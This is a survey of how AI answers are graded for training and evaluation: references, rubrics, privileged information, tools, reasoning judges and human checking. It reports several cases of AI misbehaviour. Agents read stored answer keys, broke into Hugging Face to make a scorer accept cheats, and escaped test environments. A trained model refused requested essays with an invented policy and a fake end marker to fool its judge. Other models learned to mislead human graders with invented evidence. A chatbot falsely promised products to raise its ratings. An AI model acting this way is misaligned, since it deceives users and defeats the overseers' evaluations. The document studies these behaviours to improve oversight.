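Under the theorem, a model can score every right answer at least δ higher than every wrong one even though its probability of writing a right answer has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 5, that factor is about 148. A model that started with a one in a trillion chance of solving a problem could then grade answers perfectly while still having less than one chance in six billion of solving it.

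Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles with Pythia-1B, a small language model. They trained it to prefer a correct route to an incorrect one. On maps it had not seen, it picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a correct route, even for maps in the training set. This is good evidence that a grader doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. But the theorem shows only that such graders exist. The incorrect routes in the experiment also weren't attempts to fool the grader, whereas a language model that grades essays or mathematical arguments has to grade answers from models that have learned in training to sound right.

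### Fifteen graders and fifteen graded models

Zhou and colleagues tested graders on answers of this more realistic kind by having 15 models from 2024 and 2025 grade one another without an answer key. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In all three subjects, a strong model's mistakes were harder for nearly all the graders to catch than a weak one's.

A weak model often contradicts itself, which a grader can notice without knowing the answer. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that such surface errors became less common as the models became more capable. A strong model tends to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads like a correct solution.

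Graders accepted right answers less often on harder problems, but they did not become consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. Their written reasoning shows that they often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which may explain why they rejected more right answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the verdicts that rejected a right answer contained a mistake in the grader's own solution.

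A grader that works this way loses most of the benefit of checking over solving. It has to solve the problem anyway, so its grading is limited by its problem-solving. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's ability to solve predicted its ability to grade almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems even the best graders levelled off at a balanced accuracy of around 65%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%.)

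Choosing a stronger grader helped least on the hardest problems and on answers from strong models. In those cases, GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out wrong answers, and neither raised the share of right answers by more than about ten points. Grading helped weak models much more. On a set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points higher after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

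Newer models would surely do better than these old ones on the same problems, but they also write the answers that need grading. The experiment suggests that if graders and the models they grade improve together, a grader that relies on reading won't necessarily keep up.

### Judging research proposals

For some answers, the grader has even less to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

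The researchers found this difficult too. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, where 50% is chance, and rose to 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing because the margin of error is about ten points either way. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the best models at other work.

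It is less clear that the models' choices were wrong. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which research was better. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might have improved both the researchers' and the model's judgement. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

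*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests a narrower judgement, whether a proposal is methodologically sound, using proposals taken from submissions to a machine-learning conference. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, correctly identified only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. When the prompt told it to be more aggressive, it identified 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Such a large shift from a change in wording suggests that the model had no firm standard to apply.

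### What makes checking cheap

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to grade. People can tell at a glance whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds.

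The most important factor is whether the grader can reach a verdict without solving the problem. It can do so for the Jacobian map because the conditions for a counterexample were already stated exactly, and a short calculation shows whether this map meets them. It can do so for a long proof if a fixed rule determines whether each step is correct, without requiring an understanding of the whole. It can do so for a matrix product because any error shows up in at least half of the possible tests. A research proposal has none of these features. Its value depends mostly on what the experiments would find, which a grader can't learn from reading the proposal, however carefully.

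How easy an answer is to check depends on its form as well as its subject, even in mathematics, which is supposed to be the ideal case for easy checking. Zhou and colleagues' graders did badly on difficult mathematics in prose, while Lean's kernel can check difficult formal proofs without understanding them. A developer can therefore sometimes make a task easier to grade by requiring a different form of answer. The model then has to do extra work, and somebody has to state the goal precisely enough, which may be impossible for a question like "Is this research direction promising?"

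Quick feedback from the world can serve some of the same purpose as an easy check. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, see the results and decide what to try next. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts' attempts. Choosing experiments is a different skill from grading proposals, so the result doesn't contradict TASTE. Claude could also learn from the results when it had picked a bad experiment, while models in TASTE got no feedback when they picked the worse of two proposals. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research often lacks safe feedback like this, because the direct test of whether a powerful AI system is safe would be to deploy it and see what it does.

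## Giving the grader a reference answer or a rubric

A grader that can't check an answer directly may still be able to compare it with one that somebody has already checked. Suppose a question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Without help, the grader has to work out the area or follow the model's derivation line by line. If it has a reference answer of 3, it only has to check whether the final number in the response matches. Even a grader that couldn't solve the problem can do this, so it can score a model that is much better at geometry.

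A program can often compare the answer with the reference. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program checks mathematics answers against the reference symbolically, and a language model judges only when the reference is a description that no program can match. For search questions, the program looks for an exact match, and the language model rechecks the answers that don't match in case they are right but worded differently.

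People, too, need less expertise when they have a reference. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's own researchers graded answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They considered this feasible without specialised legal training, and their verdicts agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a reference can make up for a grader's inability to answer the question. They had people label 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and compared language models' verdicts with those labels. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with people was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Giving it its own answer as a reference raised this only to 0.24. With a reference written by a person,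 agreement rose to 0.67, no worse than on the questions it had answered correctly. With good references, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with references written by a language model.

### An early test of privileged information

Material that the grader can see and the graded model can't is called privileged information. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, list several kinds besides worked solutions and reference answers:

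- guidelines for rating answers to one question, such as that an omelette recipe should mention a splash of cold water;
- people's earlier ratings of other models' answers to the same question;
- saved search results, which help with facts that change;
- descriptions of images or transcripts of audio.

They tried some of these on three benchmarks, including RewardBench, where the grader sees two responses and has to pick the one that people preferred. Rating guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%, close to the best graders trained specially for such comparisons. The cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 82.1% to 88.0%, about level with Pro without guidelines. But Pro had written many of the guidelines after seeing 20 rated responses from each of several parts of the benchmark, so some of the improvement probably came from learning which kinds of responses count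 as better in this benchmark.

Vibe-Eval, which asks questions about images, gives cleaner evidence because experts wrote a reference answer for each question. Privileged information more than doubled the correlation between the graders' ratings and the average rating of five people, and the reference answers contributed the most to this gain. With privileged information, both Gemini models correlated better with that average than individual human graders did (0.55).

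The hardest test used 148 olympiad-level problems from the MathOdyssey collection. GPT-4 Turbo could solve about 10% of them. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the official solutions, the correlation between its judgments and the experts' rose by 0.37, to 0.71. A program that compared only the final answers reached 0.60. That program has to call it a tie when both final answers are wrong, but a judge with the full solution can tell which attempt got further.

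Privileged information didn't remove every bias. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues calculated what share of Gemini Pro's errors on Vibe-Eval a simple bias could explain. With privileged information, the share that a preference for long answers could explain fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share for a preference for elaborate formatting fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. The share for a preference for the grader's own answers changed little, from 43.3% to 45.5%. These are shares of the remaining errors, so the *number* of errors favoring its own answers may still have fallen.

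The same solutions can also help the graded model. If nearly every model fails a problem, the scores are of little use for comparing models. The researchers therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each solution into three hints that did not give away the final answer. On mathematics problems that the Gemini models almost never solved, three hints raised accuracy from almost nothing to about 80%. One or two hints separated the models best, because the problems were too hard with none and too easy with all three.

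### The official answer matters more than the grader's ability

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, repeated this kind of test with much newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times, using rubrics that a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had extracted from the published exam papers. Lin's "rubric" includes the official answer as well as the grading criteria and their points.

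The choice of grader explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, while the choice of answer explained 95.6%. More reasoning effort raised Luna's scores as a writer by 0.143 of full marks, but changed the average mark it gave as a grader by 0.001. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks as the cheaper graders. Because graders can agree and all be wrong, Lin included an empty answer sheet and one containing the official answers. The empty sheet always got zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

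Lin then removed parts of the rubric on 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. The last column covers the five questions that clearly separated different models' answers, and shows how far apart the graders scored those answers compared with when they had the full rubric.

| What the graders had | Reliability | Median spread between answers |
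|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Once the graders had the official answer, the detailed criteria made almost no difference. Without either, the graders gave higher marks, and their reasoning effort began to matter. The effect on the spread varied by question. It stayed the same or grew slightly on a mathematics question and a civics question that the graders could solve themselves, but fell to between 30% and 36% on questions they could check only against the key. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a reference helps most when the grader couldn't have produced the answer.

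No human examiner marked these answers, so the experiment shows that the graders were consistent but not whether they would agree with a teacher. The "cheap" graders were also fairly capable models. The essays, which had no official answers, got nearly identical marks whatever guidance the graders had. The models may have written equally good essays, or the graders may have been unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose.

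### Training with a passage that only the judge sees

Privileged information can also supply the reward in training. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, started from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A language model turned them into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. During training, Llama-3.1-8B saw only the question and wrote 32 answers to it. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the passage and the rubric as well, and awarded points s₁, s₂ and so on for each criterion. With W points available in total, the reward was

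r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / W.

If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that earns 5, 1 and 0 gets a reward of 0.6. Partial credit is useful early in training, when a grader that only accepts or rejects might reject all 32 answers and leave the model with nothing to learn from.

On questions held back from training, the model's average reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. But the same judge scored both the training and the final test, and nobody compared its scores with a person's or another judge's, so the model may have learned what this judge rewards rather than how to answer better. Tests with fixed answer keys are better evidence of real improvement. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main set of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and by one and three points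 on two mathematics benchmarks. These figures come from a single training run, and the original model did no better on GPQA than random guessing among four options, so some of the gain could come from getting better at taking multiple-choice tests.

### How much human work a judge without references can save

Many tasks have no reference answers. A developer could then have a language model judge thousands of answers, have people check a small random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much human work this saves. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human verdict is worth at most

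1 / (1 − ρ²)

human verdicts without the judge. This holds for every unbiased method that uses the same randomly sampled data. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is wrong at least as often as the model it grades, though no more than half the time. In that case the judge can at best double the value of the human verdicts.

The factor of two follows from comparing the judge's errors with the model's. Wrong answers that the judge accepts count as errors for both. The judge's other errors are the right answers it rejects, and the model's other errors are the wrong answers the judge rejects. So if the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, it rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones, and a rejected answer is no more likely to be wrong than right.

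Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 questions right. The most useful judge with the same 10% error rate rejects all 10 wrong answers, along with 10 right ones. Without the judge, the variance of a single human verdict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the rejected fifth of the answers is still uncertain, and half of those are wrong, so the average remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. A hundred human verdicts with the judge are then worth 100 × 0.09 / 0.05 = 180 without it. If the model's error rate w is very small, the two variances are close to w and w/2, which gives the factor of two.

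Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on two benchmarks. It was less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when the leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. The limit also applies to human crowdworkers who make more mistakes than the model they grade.

The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, for example, the maximum factor is 20 instead of two. A reference answer can make judging that much easier. Writing one takes expert work, but graders can then use it for any number of attempts by any number of models, whereas a human verdict covers only one answer.

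### Somebody has to write the reference

Each of the 160 finance questions that Krumdick and colleagues commissioned took about an hour to write, and each reference answer was checked at least twice. References written by a language model can be wrong. The triangle question above comes from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark for which GPT-4 wrote the reference answers. Its answer to that question was that the area is 0 and there is no triangle. The researchers checked 40 mathematics and reasoning references and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

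A weaker model's answers make an especially bad answer key for stronger models. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions on which several newer models get right every question an older model gets right, plus some others. If the older model's answers serve as the key, each additional right answer counts as a mistake, so the scores rank the newer models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

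A faulty reference can also make a system worse if the system learns from it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running software that rewrote AI systems' instructions to raise their scores. One corrupted label in a legal compliance task led the software to delete correct rules because they conflicted with the label.

Graders also don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told language models to grade strictly by the reference provided. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted its beliefs. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement reference agreed with the grader's beliefs.

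A grader that ignores wrong references will also ignore a right one that contradicts its own mistaken belief, which is when a weak grader most needs the reference. The problem is much smaller in some stronger models. GPT-5's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

### Answers that nobody foresaw

Comparison with a reference works best when there is one right answer. In German law exams, graders must not mark a solution wrong for departing from the model answer if it is defensible and well argued. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) found no tests of automatic graders on such alternatives, or of whether graders penalise a student twice when one early mistake leads to others. Even people with a model solution can disagree widely. In one mock exam, 15 or 16 correctors had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. Their highest and lowest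 grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

A rubric can cover several acceptable answers, but a judge that has only criteria still needs some ability. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with the majority vote of three leading models. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for a criterion that the majority considered unmet in 19.8% of its verdicts, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 5.5%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Lin's graders differed far less, probably because most of the questions came with an official answer.

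A stronger judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, leading models that graded by the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's, but leading models that judged overall quality without the rubrics preferred the original's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics gave most of their points for including things, so a long answer could earn those points even if it also made false claims that no criterion covered.

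Two proposals are meant to limit this damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Neither can guarantee that the criteria include everything that matters.

### Keeping the key private

A reference gives the grader an advantage only while the graded model can't access it. How much a leak matters depends on whether the leaked material is enough to determine if an answer is right. If a model copies its answers from the key to a mathematics test, the grader is correct to accept them because they are still right. But we can no longer tell from the score whether the model can solve the problems, and if this happens in training, the model learns to look for the key.

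Leaks do more harm to hidden tests, because the tests check only a sample of what a program should do. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader runs it on 50 lists the model hasn't seen. If the program sorts them all correctly, it probably works on other lists too. But a model that has read the tests can write a program that recognises those 50 lists and returns stored results, and the grader will accept it even though it can't sort. A leaked rubric causes the same problem if a model can satisfy its criteria without giving a good answer.

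Wahi reports a case in which agents with a true pass rate of 68% got perfect scores by reading answer keys stored in their working environment. He proposes running agents in sealed environments that contain no answers, and planting a few test cases that no agent could legitimately pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

Agents have also gone to considerable lengths to find answer keys and grading code. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They found that the agents spent several days working together on ways to make the scorer accept cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped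 their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

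## Giving the grader tools, computation or time

Many tasks have no reference answer, so the grader has to work out itself whether an answer is right. Developers can let it search the web, run code, inspect the results of the model's work, reason at length or take more time.

### Web search and code

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave tools to language models that had to pick the better of two responses. For each pair, their system asks a model which tools might help. A fact-checking tool splits a response into individual claims and checks each one with a web search. A code tool runs the response's code and can write extra tests for it, and a maths tool uses the same code interpreter to redo calculations. The judge then reads the tools' findings and chooses. If no tool seems useful, a judge without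 tools decides.

The biggest gain came on hard programming problems, where judges had to choose between a correct program and one by GPT-4 that failed the tests. Without tools, they chose correctly only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing, possibly because they favoured the style of GPT-4's code. With tools that showed what happened when the program ran, a GPT-4o judge went from 38% to 72%, and one built on the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 31% to 71%, so the difference in ability between the two models hardly mattered.

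Search helped less than it first appears. The researchers planted errors in one of two long factual answers, and a GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt identified the better answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. But a more detailed prompt, which among other things asks the judge to write its own answer first, reached 78% with no tools at all, and search raised that only to 80%. Most of the improvement was available from better instructions. (People who judged the same pairs were right about 77% of the time when they didn't call it a tie.)

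On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, agreement stayed low, around 56%, and a judge with only the detailed prompt did better than every judge with tools. The code interpreter may have helped so little because it can confirm that 12 × 7 is 84, but not that the problem calls for multiplying 12 by 7. On another set of maths problems, judges with tools did better than the one with only the detailed prompt.

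Tools can also make a grader less accurate. On simple programming tasks, they lowered agreement by up to 9% for judges based on GPT-4-class models, which were already right more than 97% of the time. This may be because running the code introduced errors. Findeis and colleagues also read 30 wrong verdicts. In nine, the system had used the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response was the one that refused an unsafe request. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

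### Inspecting the computer afterwards

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. Screenshots of their work may not show whether they saved a file or changed a hidden setting. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a grader that can go and look:

1. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots, and writes three to five conditions that must hold if the agent succeeded.
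2. It marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A single violated condition means failure, and the agent succeeds only if all are satisfied.
3. If the judge can't reach a verdict, a second model, the probe, enters the live computer, looks for evidence on the unresolved conditions and reports back. Its instructions forbid it to complete or repair the work.
4. The judge updates its marks, and may send the probe in once more.

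The hard part is deciding what to look for. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed speaker's notes. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, requested a comparison of every slide, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. Looking for one slide without notes is a better check, since a single example proves failure. In another task, the probe failed to find a setting in nine steps, but found it in two when the judge's request named the menu.

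Using a bigger model as the judge didn't help. Judges ranging from a model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 agreed with the benchmarks' own checking programs 68–70% of the time, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks. Wang and colleagues then trained the small judge by reinforcement learning. A right verdict scored 1 without an inspection and 0.7 with one, a wrong verdict scored −0.7 without an inspection and −0.3 with one, and failing to reach a verdict scored −1. Under these rewards, a judge that would be right 95% of the time after an inspection should inspect whenever it is less than about 79% sure from the screenshots.

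Training raised the small judge's average agreement to 74%. On desktop tasks, the kind it had trained on, it agreed 74% of the time without inspections and 82% with up to two. GPT-5.4 did equally well on these tasks, so the trained judge's lead came from phone and web tasks. Even a trained judge with a billion parameters had a higher average than GPT-5.4. A 4-billion-parameter probe did as well as a 35-billion-parameter one.

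This is good evidence that access to the right facts can matter more to a grader than ability. But the judge learned where to look from programs that people had written to check those tasks, so the method still needs a reliable grader at an earlier stage. The trained judge was also still wrong on 37% of the web tasks.

The benefit for agents was modest. An agent trained with the VeriCUA judge's verdicts as its reward solved 132 of 280 tasks within four attempts, up from 123 before training. Training it with the untrained judge's verdicts instead brought it to 128. The trained judge requested an inspection in only about 4% of its decisions during the agent's training, so nearly all the rewards were still based on screenshots.

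### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can also use more computation without new information, by writing out its reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this helps when the judge's scores are the training reward.

Liu and colleagues defined the correct score, from 0 to 9, as the one given by gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then used these small judges to train three other models, and had gpt-oss-120b score those models' responses to new requests.

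On a fixed set of answers, more reasoning made a judge more accurate. Judges that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning scored 80, 86 and 89 for agreement with the large model, where 100 is perfect. A bigger judge could also score well without reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score immediately reached 88, compared with 86 for a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned at length.

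The two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. Models trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while the large model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. Using bigger judges only delayed the fall. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by the large model raised its agreement to 90, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but the large model's scores still fell. A judge's accuracy on answers written before training was therefore a poor guide to how reliable it would be during training.

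With judges that reasoned at length, the scores that the large model gave kept rising, but the researchers read the answers and found that they relied on a trick. When a user requested a 350-word essay on which habits to change in order to succeed, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a supposed platform policy against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a comment praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 answers that the researchers inspected. The large model still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to include a warning about the trick.

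It also fooled other judges. GPT-4.1 compared this small model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. The small model won about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Another Llama model was trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. It learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the rival's might not, and it scored within a point of OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts.

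Reasoning judges that had never imitated the large model's reasoning failed in training just as the judges without reasoning did. This is most likely because imitation and long reasoning together made the small judge a closer copy of the large one, including its weaknesses, so a trick that worked on the small judge also worked on the large one. The experiment shows that more computation can bring a judge closer to a chosen standard but can't make up for a flaw in that standard. Here the standard was the large judge, and the trick worked on it even though the essay was missing, which any person would have noticed.

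Running the reasoning judges also took four servers with eight processors each for up to 120 hours, as many machines as training the models.

### The cost of each verdict

The main resource human graders use is time. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* also discusses the choice between many quick verdicts and a few careful ones. A thousand hours of expert time could produce 20,000 three-minute verdicts or 1,000 one-hour verdicts. The better choice depends on how much the model learns from each verdict. If larger models can learn from fewer examples, developers might do best with a small number of careful verdicts. People often neglect this possibility when they think about future oversight.

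Late verdicts are a separate problem from expensive ones. An agent that has to wait for approval of a risky action gets less done, and training that continually updates the model works worse when verdicts arrive late. Some actions may also be too subtle to assess even with a project's whole budget, in which case the argument about cost no longer applies.

An early and well-known experiment tested graders who were short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,800 words, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Groups of three to five people without a time limit had established the right answers, so the questions were not too hard for people to answer.

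The researchers trained two small models, both old by now, on rewards that imitated human approval. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest of its problem's tests, out of an average of 34. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Their verdicts on the trained model's answers in that version were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

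The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write less readable programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. A longer time limit would at least have let the graders read the passage, but Wen and colleagues didn't have anyone judge the same answers with more time, so we can't tell how much it would have helped.

### Grading after the consequences are known

Sometimes a grader needs to wait for the results of an answer rather than spend longer checking it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see the full list of products and features, while the customer has to ask. If the customer needs an 8K television and none is on offer, a chatbot that falsely promises 8K may get a better rating at the end of the conversation than an honest one, because the customer discovers the problem only after buying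 the television.

The researchers measured how well customers really did. Buying nothing counts as 0 and buying something unsuitable as −1. Buying something suitable counts as the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when an $800 model would have done gets 0.8. They trained one chatbot on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. Then 200 real people used the chatbots:

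| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings could not tell the two chatbots apart, although one was leaving its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

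When a customer rates a chatbot immediately, the rating depends on what they expect to happen, which the chatbot can influence. Waiting until the outcome is known lets the customer rate that instead. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome also works, even one produced by the chatbot's own model, as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The simulator may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by what it tells the customer, so it has no reason to mislead.

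Hindsight showed these graders a fact that the chatbot had known from the start and had been able to misrepresent, so it removed the chatbot's advantage without giving the graders anything the chatbot lacked. This is easy in a shop, where a single fact can settle whether a purchase was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of consequences will need a better method. This kind of hindsight also would not expose a chatbot that talked people out of a good purchase, because customers who didn't buy anything learned no more about the products.

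Real outcomes can keep a grader accurate as the model changes. In a small-scale experiment, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) trained a model against a learned grader and ran the model's programs to measure how well they worked. With a fixed grader, the grader's scores rose while the reward measured by running the programs fell by 90%. When the grader was continually updated with a 10% stream of real results, the measured reward was six times as high as with the fixed grader. It was also higher than with a grader updated on the same number of labels from a language model, which suggests that the benefit came from the real results and not merely from the updates. In a simpler test, labels from running the programs that the grader was currently selecting were about ten times as efficient as labels from running random programs.

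### When checking makes the verdict worse

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that a grader with more opportunity to check is not necessarily more accurate, and may even be less so. They recruited 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The answers were right 75% of the time, and the participants knew only that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question, they stated their confidence before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching online for about 20 minutes.

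After this work they were right 73–74% of the time. Someone who had accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%. Their research made them more confident even in wrong answers, although their overall shift towards GPT-4 was smaller when its answer was wrong.

The participants' written explanations suggest why. Many looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," one wrote about a wrong answer. Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and an amateur's search finds nothing against a right answer 95% of the time and nothing against a wrong answer 80% of the time. Finding nothing should then raise confidence in the answer only from 75% to 78%.

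Half the participants also received questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These didn't help overall. Experts reviewed the questions written for wrong answers and thought only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues offered a later group $15 for each correct answer and let them research for longer than 20 minutes. Few used the extra time, and the group's confidence in wrong answers still rose.

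Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer and got 73% right on average. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen it, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove that seeing the answer lowered the others' scores, but the questions were clearly answerable with a search engine.

An assistant that does the research for the grader can cause similar trouble. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher describes giving human raters an AI fact-checker that can search the web. It may make raters more accurate on average, but when it is wrong, they may do worse than they would alone. Raters may also distrust it when it is right. Her team was considering other ways to present its findings, such as showing the evidence without a verdict.

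Language models can make similar mistakes when they have a few checks that look reliable. In an informal experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented worlds, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both debaters had a page-long description of the world. The judge did not, but could check single statements with another model, which had the description and replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of 318 debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer.

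| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but that is too few debates to rule out an error rate of several percent.

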